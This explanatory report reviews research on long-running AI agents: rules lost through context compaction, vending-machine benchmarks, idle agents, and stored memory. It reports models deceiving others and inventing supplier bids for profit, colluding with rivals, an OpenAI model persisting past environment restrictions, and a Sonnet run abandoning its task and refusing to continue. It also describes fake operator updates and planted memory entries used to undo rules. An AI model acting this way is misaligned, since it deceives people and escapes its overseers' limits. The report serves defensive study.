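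Keeping the rules in the context did not always prevent violations. In an earlier experiment with six other kinds of task, agents that could still see the rules broke them in 9% of the runs where a forbidden action was possible, compared with 55% when the rules were missing. Where the harness blocked the forbidden action, the rate was necessarily 0%, because the researchers counted only actions that took effect. A harness that withholds the delete tool until Yue approves doesn't depend on what the agent remembers.

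### Rules lost over several compactions

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, studied larger models on jobs that lasted hours. In one benchmark, the agent had to rebuild an existing program from scratch without copying the original, accessing the internet or wrapping the original in new code. These three rules appeared once, in the first message, and the researchers checked every summary for them.

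| Model | Average compactions per run, at a threshold of 160,000 tokens | Rules missing from a summary, out of three | Summaries missing all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 0.51 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1 | 1.76 | 25% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 27.7 | 2.73 | 80% |

The compaction counts cover all three benchmarks in the study. The prompt for the summary included an explicit request for constraints that should persist, so requesting them is not enough to preserve them, at least for the two OpenAI models.

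Across the models, an average of 0.92 of the three rules were missing after the first compaction, 1.93 after the tenth and 2.65 after the thirtieth. This rise probably exaggerates what happens within a single run. Opus 4.6 compacted least often and kept the most rules, so its runs contribute little to the later averages, and 2.65 is close to GPT-5.3-Codex's overall figure. But there is good reason to expect some increase, because each summary is based on the one before, and a lost rule comes back only if someone restates it. Chen tested repeated compactions directly and found that violations rose from 0% with no compactions to 78% after four.

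Losing the rules did not visibly affect the agents' work. Compacting earlier, and so more often, made no measurable difference to the scores of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, because the agents could reread their files to see what they had done. A company that judges its agent by finished work would not notice that the rules were gone. The experiment can't show that the missing rules caused cheating, because the cheating the researchers found began before the first compaction.

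Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions with Claude Code, in which users had given 269 instructions that still applied when compaction took place. The summaries kept 81% of these instructions. They lost only 6% of descriptions of what to build, but 36% of instructions on how to work and 37% of limits on what the agent could touch. A limit such as "don't touch the payment module" may exist only in the conversation, whereas a feature also leaves traces in the code.

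Wang and colleagues found a much lower average survival rate, 17%. They mostly tested smaller open models and inserted one unrelated instruction into about 100,000 tokens of other text, often pieced together from separate conversations. The 81% comes from people giving instructions about their actual work, so it is the better guide for a coding agent. Even in those sessions, a single compaction lost more than a third of the prohibitions.

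### Does a restart bring the rules back?

Losing rules through compaction makes an agent more likely to break them as a session goes on, even if each compaction is no more dangerous than the last. Suppose that in the invented example, each compaction has a 10% chance of removing the rule about the live database. The rule then has a 66% chance of surviving the four compactions by step 400, and a 28% chance of surviving the twelve by early morning. If an agent without the rule breaks it 38% of the time when it has reason to, as in Chen's experiment, the chance of a violation each time it has reason to rises from zero at the start of the run to 27% after ten hours.

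A reset removes this risk if the new session starts with the company's original instructions. If the agent instead starts from its own latest summary or notes, the risk remains, because the rule may already be missing from them. An altered instruction in persistent memory could also carry the problem into later sessions.

Compacting earlier may not help. Wang and colleagues found that, in one test setting, about 90% of instructions survived compaction of a 10,000-token context, and that fewer survived in longer contexts. But an agent that compacts every 10,000 tokens does so far more often, and a rule with a 90% chance of surviving each compaction has only about a 35% chance of surviving ten.

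### Keeping rules out of the summary

In Chen's remedy, called constraint pinning, the harness stores the rules separately, inserts them word for word after every compaction, and checks that they are still there, so keeping them does not depend on the summariser. With pinning, none of the seven models broke a rule in the main test. The rules took up about 47 tokens. In a separate check, the agents completed 99% of the permitted tasks, so they did not simply refuse more often.

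Wang and colleagues had a separate component extract instructions from the conversation and append them to the summary. More than 90% of the instructions survived, and agents followed them in 93 to 96% of the tests. Asking the summariser to look for instructions helped less, and fewer than 40% survived in the hardest setting. Extraction is the step most likely to fail for rules that users give casually mid-session, because the harness can append only what it recognises as a rule.

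If the company knows a rule in advance, a simpler solution is to put it in the system message, the standing instructions that many harnesses don't compact. In Chen's tests, compaction caused no extra violations of rules placed there. It raised the violation rate by 50 percentage points when the same rules came from a user's message and by 45 when they came from a memory entry.

Pinning needs a way to lift a rule, since Yue's condition was supposed to end as soon as she approved the deletions. But someone can also pretend to lift one. When Chen inserted a fake policy update in the operator's name into the recent context, violations rose from 0% to 17%. Labelling the pinned rules as impossible to override only reduced this to 10%. Messages from the real operator and from an impostor both reach the model as text in the same context, so a genuine rule change has to reach the harness by another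 route.

An attacker can also target the summary, for instance with a web page that contains an instruction to omit old policies. Chen's standard version of this attack caused no more violations on average than ordinary compaction (28% compared with 30%). Versions tailored to each model were much more effective, raising Claude Sonnet 4.6's violation rate from 0% under the standard attack to 65%. Chen writes that the tailored attacks defeat every model, but tested them on only three.

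### What to count instead of hours

These results suggest that the number of compactions would predict lost instructions better than running time, which also depends on the agent's speed. An agent can also lose a rule in a short run. The agent in the rollback test broke its instructions on its third turn.

A limit on compactions has to be specific to the agent and the model that writes its summaries. Four compactions might be acceptable with Claude Opus 4.6, whereas GPT-5.3-Codex usually lost most of the rules at each compaction. Checking for the rules themselves is more direct. After each compaction, the harness could compare the new context with the company's list and restore any missing rule, or stop the agent if the rest of the summary contradicts that rule.

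That check would not detect a rule that is still in the context but that the agent no longer reliably follows. A larger context window makes compaction less frequent but surrounds the rule with more text, which can weaken its effect, and OpenAI has reported that one of its own models retained instructions less well on long runs. The company could test for both problems by asking the agent to do something forbidden late in a trial run, once before a compaction and once after several. Its 20-minute test ended before the first compaction, so it could not have revealed whether rules are lost in compaction. Lowering the compaction threshold would fit several compactions into a short trial, but the result might overstate how well rules survive, because summaries of short contexts tend to keep more of them.

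## What happened when agents ran for days or weeks?

Experiments on context length, step count or compaction try to change one thing at a time, but during a long run all three increase together. Since 2025, several groups have left agents running for hours or days. The agents of 2025 usually stopped making progress, often after a small misunderstanding. The best models of 2026 keep working for much longer, and at OpenAI that persistence caused new problems. Few of these runs had a control group, so they are better evidence of how long runs fail than of whether length caused the failures.

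### A simulated vending machine

In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025), founders of the agent-testing company Andon Labs, put language models in charge of a simulated vending machine business. The agent starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee. It finds wholesalers, orders goods by email, sets prices and collects the cash, while a sub-agent does physical jobs such as restocking. Each action advances the simulated clock by five minutes to five hours.

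A run ended after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent failed to pay the fee for ten days in a row. OpenAI's o3-mini reached day 222 of the simulation, but most runs took five to ten hours of real time. The agent's context held the latest 30,000 tokens, and it could save notes in a scratchpad and two databases. The researchers tested nine models, running each five times.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with the highest average, $2,218, although its worst run ended with $476. A person who tried the task once, for five hours, finished with $844. Only Sonnet and o3-mini beat that on average.

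The failures usually began when an agent tried to restock the machine too early. On the morning of the expected arrival date in a supplier's email, it told its sub-agent to restock, although the goods might not arrive until later that day, and the sub-agent reported an error. Many of the agents treated the error as a crisis, where a person would probably have checked again in the afternoon. In its shortest run, Sonnet declared the business closed, reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a financial crime, and spent nearly 700 messages refusing to continue. Claude 3.5 Haiku sent a supplier daily legal threats, with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second. In one run, o3-mini spent about 1,300 messages describing its tool calls in prose instead of making them.

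A few runs recovered. In one, Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote at message 245 that its business had failed. More than 800 messages later, it used the date on an old email to infer that its goods had arrived, and started selling again.

The first mistake in these runs looks like exposure, because every order gave the agent another chance to misjudge a delivery. What followed looks more like ageing, because the agent's own alarmed messages filled the context while the record of calmer, earlier weeks dropped out. Restarting with a fresh context and an accurate stock list might have rescued such a run, but the researchers did not try this.

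### Did the breakdowns come from a full context?

Backlund and Petersson compared the day each model stopped selling with the day its 30,000-token context filled up, averaging both over the model's runs.

| Model | Day sales stopped | Day context was full |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 102 | 51 |
| o3-mini | 86 | 52 |
| GPT-4o mini | 71 | 57 |
| GPT-4o | 65 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 50 | 47 |
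| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 35 | 33 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 25 | 111 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 15 | 9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 8 | 32 |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.17, which the researchers took as a sign that memory limits did not cause the breakdowns. But without one model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, the correlation is 0.81. That model's average and worst results in the paper are identical, so they may come from a single run. Even a correlation of 0.81 would be weak evidence that memory limits caused the breakdowns, because an agent that does less each day both fills its context later and gets through more days before its messages run out.

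The gap between the two dates is better evidence. Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its context had stopped growing, so growth can't explain a breakdown that late. A full context could still have made each day riskier than the first ones, and once it was full, the harness was also discarding the agent's oldest messages. Seven of the nine models stopped selling after their context was full, which is consistent with either explanation.

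As a vending agent, GPT-4o mini did worse with a context of 60,000 tokens than with 10,000, whereas Mittal found that shortening the context was harmful. Both results could be right, because the vending agent could look up its stock and bank balance at any time, so losing old messages mattered less. But the comparison is weak because each setting had five runs and the results varied widely between them.

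Saved notes helped less than one might expect. Sonnet wrote a long summary of each day to its scratchpad and never read one back.

### The same job with newer models

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* is a harder and longer version of the test. Each run covers a simulated year and takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Suppliers may try to cheat the agent, deliveries can be late, and customers demand refunds. The agent also has better tools for notes and reminders. According to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, an online summary of the benchmark, the harness automatically trims the context when it reaches the limit of 69,000 tokens.

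In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with an average balance of $15,515 over five runs, followed by Claude Opus 5 with $11,182 and Claude Opus 4.7 with $10,937. Andon Labs reports that the best models tend to use their tools at a steady rate all year, "with no signs of performance degradation". In the first version, all nine models had on average stopped selling before their runs ended. A long run therefore doesn't inevitably cause an agent to stop working. The better tools may explain some of the improvement, but every model on the new leaderboard had them, and the scores still differ widely.

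An agent can run for a year without getting worse and still earn far less than a good strategy would. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in the year, four times what Astra made.

Models can also raise their final balance through behaviour that an employer wouldn't want. Andon Labs had found that Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview deceived others to make more money. Its *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports no such deception by Opus 4.8, which scored lower. Opus 5 then set a record while inventing supplier bids, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). A lower balance may therefore mean that a model has become more honest, rather than worse at keeping track of its work. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer benchmark, examines how agents' performance changes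 over time, on the grounds that final outcomes reveal little about why agents succeed or fail.

Andon Labs also runs an Arena, where several agents each operate a machine at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another. In a round in July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol finished with about $7,400, Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200, according to TechFeed's summary of a RuntimeWire article. The agents knew that their rivals were AI systems but not which models, because they all used human pseudonyms. RuntimeWire reported that Opus 5 had colluded with its rivals.

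Collusion doesn't require any decline in performance, since an agent can fix prices as competently in its last month as in its first. Resetting one agent may not end the collusion, because the others still have the agreement in their contexts or notes and can propose it again.

### Real customers

The simulated customers in Vending-Bench follow a formula based on prices, weather and the day of the week, so they don't learn as real customers do. In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs had an agent run a small shop with real goods. According to IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026), the agent could research suppliers, handle requests, set prices and manage stock, but the first phase made no profit because mistakes and exploitable discounts compounded.

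This kind of ageing happens partly outside the agent. Suppose one customer talks the agent into a discount and tells ten colleagues how. The agent then faces harder customers in its second week than in its first, even if it starts each day with an empty context. After a reset, the customers would still know the trick, and the agent might lose its record of who had used it.

The second phase of Anthropic and Andon Labs' experiment went better, but they had introduced a newer model, revised instructions, extra tools and new roles at the same time, so nobody can say which of them helped. Putting a second agent in charge also doesn't guarantee better decisions. In a newspaper's offices, one agent ran a vending kiosk while another acted as its chief executive. Futurism reported that they started with $1,000 and lost it after buying items that included a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and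 a live fish.

### Idle agents and hourly resets

The most direct report of ageing in a long run comes from *Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, 2026), a study of play among agents on a simulated island with some blocks, a rock and a ring. The agents had no assigned task, only instructions that described them as curious and easily bored. Thirteen of them, running Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, spent 30 hours there. They climbed hills, built towers and invented their own versions of bowling and basketball.

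The harness reset each agent every hour. The agent kept its files, which included a list of what it had learned and a log of what it had done. Five minutes before each reset, it received an instruction to update them.

The agents were reset every hour because, according to an appendix, they became less active after a few hours and often fell into idling loops, even though the coding software already compacted their context. The resets helped.

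If that is right, this is a form of ageing that a restart can reduce but compaction cannot. It also fits the vending agents that stopped selling. But the researchers don't give activity figures from before and after the resets or say how many runs they saw idling, and the main experiment had no control group without resets. Each reset also restored the island to its original state, so an agent that had thrown its ring into the sea got it back. Some of the renewed activity may have come from having things to play with again.

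The harness may have contributed to the idling. Whenever an agent ended its turn, the harness sent it the same message asking it to continue, and a resting agent sometimes replied with a single full stop. After many such exchanges, the context contains a long series of nearly empty replies, which the model may then imitate, much as the agents in Arike and colleagues' trading simulation seemed to imitate their own earlier trades. A summary that describes the agent as resting could keep the pattern going, while a new session would break it. This is a guess, and an agent with no required task may also idle more readily than one halfway through a database migration.

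Resets did not remove every long-run effect. Two agents still spent noticeable time doing nothing. The files also led one agent to draw a picture on the ground in 25 consecutive sessions, each time checking its list for a shape it hadn't made yet. Overall, though, the 30 hours improved the agents. In a later test, they placed an average of 10.3 objects on the island's highest point in an hour, compared with 3.5 for agents that had never been there.

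An agent can also become idle because of something that happened to it. The testing company Vals AI had Astra play Minecraft for 141 hours, and it got further than any other AI system had. Then an exploding monster destroyed the chest holding its best equipment and the bed where it would respawn. For the next several hours it did little but farm potatoes, according to Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes*. With only one run, nobody can tell how much of this came from the loss and how much from the days of play before it. A reset would not have restored the equipment, but it could have cleared the agent's record of its recent failures.

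### A model that kept going

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model designed to work by itself for very long periods, which had recently disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős. OpenAI allowed limited, monitored use of the model within the company, but paused access after the model pursued its goals by acting outside its users' instructions and the restrictions on its environment. The company's existing tests, some of them intended for models that work for shorter periods, had not revealed this behavior.

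Part of the explanation is that persistence gives a model more opportunities to take unwanted actions, as OpenAI writes. Its earlier models would stop and return to the user when they met a restriction, while this one often kept trying, in one case for an hour before it succeeded. In that case, a 20-minute test would have ended before the model got past the restriction, and a 20-minute session limit would have stopped it unless the next session resumed the attempt from the saved notes.

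OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs. After it trained the new model to remember them, the model remained aligned through longer runs. This agrees with the experiments on goal drift and compaction, but OpenAI doesn't say whether the instructions had disappeared from the context or were still there but had less influence. The difference matters to other companies because they can restore a missing rule but usually can't retrain the model.

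Before restoring access, OpenAI also turned the incidents into new tests and gave users a better view of long sessions. It built a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions, because steps that look acceptable one by one can add up to something nobody would approve. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether to let it continue. OpenAI does not list a limit on session length among its changes.

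To check the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. By 20 July, several weeks after access resumed, the company had seen no serious circumvention. These results are encouraging, but OpenAI was judging its own work and published no failure rates or session lengths. It also warns that the model did not always attempt the same actions when a situation was replayed. Because the training and monitoring changed together, it is unclear how much either would have achieved alone.

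The island agents and OpenAI's model need different limits. An agent that goes idle wastes money but does little harm, and the harness can detect it by counting actions per hour. An agent that keeps trying to get past a restriction looks busy and productive by that measure. A session limit meant to prevent idling may do nothing to stop these attempts.

### Long sessions or many short ones?

Some very long projects have succeeded. In September 2026, an enthusiast who goes by CozyBlaze had Astra play the puzzle game Portal from start to finish. It took about 24 hours and 3,336 tool calls, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours*. Astra averaged about one call every 26 seconds, close to the pace of the invented overnight agent, and took almost three times as many steps.

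Portal is a forgiving test of a long run, however. The game consists of separate rooms, and mistakes in one have few consequences in the next, whereas an error in the first hour of a coding project can affect every file written afterwards. The game also stayed paused while the model was thinking.

Jarred Sumner's port of Bun, a program for running JavaScript code, to the programming language Rust is closer to a company's real work. It took 11 days in July 2026, but Sumner divided it into about 50 workflows. Run one after another without a break, they would have averaged a little over five hours each, though some presumably ran at the same time and so could have lasted longer. The project's length therefore doesn't show that any agent worked coherently for 11 days in one session.

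Large token counts can also mislead. Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a newsletter's early-access account, claims that the model stayed coherent over billions of tokens in a single agent thread. No current context window holds a billion tokens. Such totals often count text again each time the model rereads it, so an agent with 100,000 tokens in its context would pass a billion after 10,000 steps. A run of that length would still be impressive, but the claim of coherence rests on the testers' impression rather than a measurement.

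The length of a run can therefore mean at least three things, and the longest-sounding runs are not always the longest in real time.

| Run | Simulated time | Real time | What happened to the context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench | Up to 222 days | Mostly 5–10 hours | Only the latest 30,000 tokens stayed |
| Vending-Bench 2 | 1 year | Not given | Trimmed, reportedly at 69,000 tokens |
| The island | None | 30 hours | Reset every hour |
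| Portal | None | About 24 hours | Not given |
| Minecraft | None | 141 hours | Not given |

In the runs where we know how the context was handled, the harness regularly removed text from it. The best vending agents' steady performance over a year is therefore evidence that an agent can work for thousands of steps with a short, constantly trimmed context, but not that it can work with one that has grown to a million tokens. The island runs are evidence about one-hour sessions connected by notes.

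This makes it hard to say how much of a long run's success is due to the model and how much to the harness. Chen and colleagues report that the same model completes longer tasks in a better harness, and they count how much each contributes among the most important open questions in the field. A company can treat somebody else's 11-day project as evidence for its own long runs only if it divides and checks the work in the same way, rather than giving the same model one enormous task and leaving it overnight.

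### How much a few runs can prove

Five runs are too few to show that an agent is reliable. An agent with a 45% chance of breaking down in each run would complete five without a breakdown about one time in twenty. To show with 95% confidence that the chance is below 5%, a company would need 59 runs without a breakdown. At Portal's price of $571 a run, that would cost about $34,000. If each run took 141 hours, like the Minecraft test, doing them one at a time would take more than eleven months.

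By then, the model would probably be out of date. Andon Labs published its results for Opus 4.8 at the end of May 2026 and had Opus 5 in its Arena before the end of July. A company could finish sooner by running its tests in parallel, but a single run that lasts for months can still end after a newer model has replaced the one being tested.

The runs that people hear about are also not typical. The Minecraft test attracted attention because of the potatoes, and developers are more likely to announce a difficult port they completed than one they gave up on after three days. Benchmarks such as Vending-Bench avoid some of this bias by reporting an average over every run. But nobody knows how many private long runs ended in an idling loop, so the successful projects don't show how often long runs succeed.

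A control group would help more than another impressive run. Cloos and colleagues, who spent about $8,000 on all the runs in their paper, could have run another thirteen agents, restoring the island every hour but letting each agent's session continue with compaction alone. Comparing actions per hour between the two groups would have shown how much of the improvement came from emptying the context.

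## Does memory carried between sessions change an agent that was already tested?

The island agents kept only their files through each reset, yet they eventually outperformed newcomers. If notes can improve an agent without changing its model, they can also make it worse or lead it to break rules it followed during testing.

A test before deployment covers one combination of model, tools and memory, and the memory is usually empty. The company may freeze the model and the tools afterwards, but the agent keeps adding notes to its memory, and nobody has tested it with those notes. The test result still applies only if what the agent stores during ordinary use doesn't change the behaviour that was measured. Experiments since 2025 show that stored memory often does change it. However, researchers designed most of these experiments to provoke failures, so they are weak evidence of how often memory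 causes failures in everyday use.

### From a stored note to an action

An agent writing a note has to guess what will matter later, and it may record too much or too little. *MemEvoBench* (2026), a benchmark of how safely agents behave with misleading memories, gives the example of a user who reports that caffeine relieves headaches. The agent stores this as soon as the user confirms it, and one person's experience can then be mistaken for medical advice.

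Many systems later merge or shorten their notes, which can create claims that nobody made. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes an office assistant that handled two emails about severance pay, one offering an employee £15,000 and the other offering a colleague £25,000. The software merged them into a note that European staff receive £15,000 to £25,000. When a third employee asked what to expect, the assistant promised £20,000.

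Before the agent acts, the harness either loads the notes directly, as Claude Code does, or searches for entries that resemble the current task. The search can retrieve the wrong entry. In an example from Al-Tawaha and colleagues, a diabetic patient asks a medical practice's assistant about medication, and the assistant retrieves another diabetic patient's notes and includes that patient's details in its reply. The search can also miss the right entry because too many similar ones rank above it.

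The model can give a memory too much weight even after a good search. One assistant in the study used an old postcode from memory even though the email thread it was answering contained the correction.

*Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) locates such errors by replacing parts of the process with perfect versions. The researchers first question the agent normally. Then they give it the right stored entries, which removes retrieval error, and finally the relevant passages of the original conversations. If accuracy in these three conditions were 60%, 75% and 95%, retrieval would account for 15 points of the loss, writing and consolidation for 20, and the model's use of the evidence for the last 5. A company can use this breakdown to decide what to repair, since a better model won't help much if the search never retrieves the right entry.

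Zhu and colleagues ran ten memory systems through 50 simulated sessions. The table shows the results at session 50 for four of the systems, all using Claude Haiku 5.5.

| Memory system | Facts no longer stored | Accuracy lost to similar entries | Changed facts answered with an old value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stores every conversation and searches them | 0% | 29 points | 56% |
| Rewrites the whole memory to fit a limit | 88% | 23 points | 13% |
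| Lets the agent manage its own notes | 1% | 3 points | 4% |
| Turns conversations into short entries and searches those (SimpleMem) | 0% | 4 points | 6% |

Two of these four systems lost very little on any measure, so a growing memory doesn't have to become unreliable. Zhu and colleagues stress, though, that no system was best on every measure. The model matters as much as the design, since self-managed notes lost 76% of the facts when GPT-4o mini wrote them.

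Changing the model can also damage a sound memory. In the system that rewrites its whole memory, switching from Claude Haiku 4.5 to Haiku 5.5 at session 30 reduced the share of facts that survived to session 50 by 64 percentage points. Haiku 5.5 kept much less each time it rewrote the memory.

These figures come from direct questions, which make recall easier. Accuracy was lower on tasks that depended on a stored fact, such as writing an email to "my gym". Most of the failed replies looked complete, and only a minority asked the user for the missing detail. A company that checks its agent's memory with direct questions will probably overestimate how well it recalls facts during tasks.

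### Copying past work

Many agents store finished tasks and retrieve the ones most similar to a new task as examples. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied three such agents. One writes code to answer clinicians' questions about medical records, one plans a car's path and one identifies attacks on a network. The more a new task resembled a stored one, the more the agent's output resembled the stored output, a tendency the researchers call experience following. This helps when the stored output was right, but the agent also tends to repeat mistakes in stored outputs. If it then stores the result, it has another bad example to copy in later tasks.

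Each agent started with 100 to 180 examples and then worked through 1,200 to about 2,400 tasks, with different rules for what to keep. The table shows the share of tasks each agent got right.

| What the agent added to its memory | Medical records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every task | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Tasks that an automatic evaluator approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
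| Tasks that matched the known answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |
| The same, with unhelpful examples deleted later | 42.7% | 51.8% | 67.7% |

Storing every task was worse than adding nothing, while storing only correct work helped all three agents and more than doubled the first one's accuracy. To check whether bad examples were responsible, the researchers repeated the driving test with the same retrieved examples but corrected their outputs. The agent did better immediately, and when it stored every task, the gap between the corrected and uncorrected runs widened over time. The agent's own errors caused this ageing, which resembles self-conditioning except that the errors persist after a reset.

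Xiong and colleagues got their best results by comparing each output with a known answer, which a company usually doesn't have. A coding agent can run tests instead, but they only catch faults that somebody thought to test for. The automatic evaluator, based on a language model, had mixed results as a substitute for known answers. It nearly doubled accuracy on medical records but left the driving agent worse off than with no additions to memory. When it also chose what to delete, the network agent's score fell from 60.7% to 53.1%.

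Most of these experiments used GPT-4o mini, so the size of the gains and losses may not carry over to current agents. Experience following also appeared with the larger GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.

### Preferences that become settings

A true and harmless memory can still change how an agent carries out an unrelated task. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that remembers that its user likes to skim novels. When the user asks it to merge a large product catalogue into a live system, the agent sets the validation to "quick" instead of "comprehensive".

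The researchers wrote 105 scenarios in which a personal trait, such as thrift or impatience, should not affect a professional task. They ran each one with no memories, with neutral memories and with memories that expressed the trait. Across eight models, neutral memories shifted 5 to 12% of the critical settings to a worse value, while the trait memories shifted 38 to 83%.

Those rates describe a worst case, because an AI system had revised the scenarios over several rounds to produce as much drift as possible. In a less tailored test, the researchers gave each scenario memories written for another scenario about the same trait. Gemini 3.1 Pro still showed 85% of the original effect, and GPT-5.4 showed 41%. Drift also persisted with three widely used memory frameworks, partly because the software often dropped the personal context when it stored a preference, so a remark about leisure reading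 could be retrieved as a general instruction to be quick.

Dabas and colleagues used an AI scanner to look for settings of this kind in 6,062 real tools on 288 servers in a public registry. It flagged 608 of them. The researchers then tested copies of the tools' descriptions and induced drift in 42 of 50 flagged tools and 3 of 50 unflagged ones. If those rates held for all the scanned tools, about 840 would be susceptible, including about 330 of the 5,454 that the scanner did not flag. One vulnerable tool creates projects on GitLab, a site for hosting code. When the agent had memories of a user who was relaxed about risk, it made a project containing regulated health software public instead of private.

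Telling GPT-5.4 to ignore irrelevant memories lowered its rate of bad settings from 50% to 33%, still far above the 7% with neutral memories. A separate filter removed every misleading memory in these scenarios, where personal and professional matters were easy to tell apart. In 50 harder cases, the filter kept only 61% of the relevant memories and let through 10% of the irrelevant ones.

### Safety after ordinary work

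Memory can also weaken an agent's refusals. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B fix a set of ordinary software bugs over three rounds and save the strategies it learned. They then asked it for harmful code. Its refusal rate fell from 99.4% without the saved strategies to 54.4% with them, and the share of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The researchers compared the strategies only with an empty memory, so it is unclear whether the agent's own experience caused the change or whether any long block of coding advice would have had the same effect.

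In another experiment, a customer service agent dealt with simulated users for 100 rounds, and researchers gave it ten test requests after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when the agent suddenly became much less safe. Between rounds 50 and 60, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it then treated refunds as a way to get good ratings. A company that tested the agent at round 50 would have approved it shortly before this change.

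Comparing an agent's early and late behaviour can mislead, because its work may have changed as well as its memory. Al-Tawaha and colleagues ran an email agent on a real mailbox from the energy company Enron, with messages up to August 2001, a few months before the company went bankrupt. Violations accumulated whether or not the agent had memory, as the emails became more sensitive.

To isolate the effect of memory, researchers saved a copy of the agent's memory after every 200 interactions and tested each copy with the same 40 requests, without letting the agent store anything from the test. They counted an unsafe answer as a violation only if the agent answered the same request safely without memory and the unsafe content came from a stored item. In a simulated medical practice and a simulated university office, the violation rate reached 30 to 50% for memory designs that searched widely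 through the whole history, but stayed at around 10 to 20% for a design that favoured recent items.

An empty memory can't cause a violation under this definition, so some increase from zero is built into the measure. The continued rise as the widely searched memories grew is more telling, and it didn't occur with the recent-items design. Shuffling the interactions left most of the rise in place, which suggests that content mattered more than order. The rates are inflated because the researchers chose requests that had already caused violations in a pilot. Randomly chosen requests produced fewer violations, with the same upward trend.

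Al-Tawaha and colleagues also tested OpenClaw, the agent that deleted Yue's emails, and a similar platform called SecLaw. Each agent had a saved note about a routine task, and following the note would expose a password or another credential. The researchers surrounded this note with up to 20,000 tokens of harmless notes about other work. Exposures became more common as the harmless notes grew, in all seven combinations of model and platform, and no agent flagged the danger. Claude Opus 4.6 showed the smallest increase. With GPT-5.4, the exposure rate reached 10% on OpenClaw and 30% on SecLaw, although the test had only 20 tasks. The extra notes may have done harm just by making the context longer, as in the experiments on context fill. Even so, an agent that reloads such notes would have the same problem from the first step of every session.

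### Entries that an attacker plants

Resetting an agent can end the effect of a malicious web page or tool response if the text was only in the agent's context. If the agent saved the text to memory, later sessions may load it again, and the compromise then outlasts the original session. *Isolated but Exposed* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with a compromised outside tool, and keeping each user's memory separate did not prevent the attack. After a suspected attack, a company therefore has to inspect or restore the memory as well as restart the agent. Deleting the planted entry may not be enough if consolidation has already copied its content into other entries. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) lists checks after deletion and records of where entries came from among the field's main gaps.

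### What a ban on memory would cost

A company could avoid this by switching memory off or freezing it in its tested state. Xiong and colleagues' medical agent would have been 16.9% accurate with a frozen memory, compared with the 42.7% it reached with a well-maintained one. The driving agent would have lost 11 points and the network agent 7.

Earlier systems also benefited from stored experience. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) cites Reflexion, which saved written feedback on its attempts and used it to improve later decisions, and Voyager, which played Minecraft and built a library of reusable code. Neither changed its model's weights.

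Banning memory can also make an agent less safe. If a user tells the overnight agent not to touch the payment module, an agent without memory needs that warning again every night, and eventually somebody will forget to give it. The company could add the rule to the standing instructions, but then a person has to notice every correction worth keeping. A ban is probably least harmful for one-off jobs and most harmful for similar tasks that recur, which are also the tasks where a bad example in memory does the most harm.

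### Why a session limit does not limit memory

Cutting the overnight run into thirty sessions of 40 steps would leave the memory in place and could make it change faster. If the agent updates its notes at the end of each session, it would make 1,800 updates in two months instead of 60. If each update has a one in a thousand chance of storing a harmful rule, the chance of storing at least one in that time rises from 6% to 83%. The risk per update might be lower because short sessions leave less to write about, but the session limit would not remove a harmful rule once the agent has stored it.

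The equivalent of a reset for memory is restoring an earlier copy. A company can save the memory the agent had when it passed its test and return to it when something goes wrong. This undoes all damage to the memory since the test, but it also erases everything useful the agent has learned.

### Limits on the memory itself

Al-Tawaha and colleagues' design, which favoured recent items, gives some support for limiting the age of memory entries. But an age limit also removes old facts that are still true, and it does not protect against new mistakes, such as the refund that misled the service agent within ten rounds. Xiong and colleagues had more success deleting entries that the agent rarely retrieved, which cut the medical agent's memory from 1,012 records to 302 with no loss of accuracy.

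A limit on the number of entries keeps the memory small enough for a person to read. The medical agent did well with a cap of 100 records, as long as a reliable check decided which ones to keep. But Dabas and colleagues found that a small share of misleading memories could cause nearly as much drift as a full set. In systems that rewrite their notes, the content can also change completely while the number of entries stays the same.

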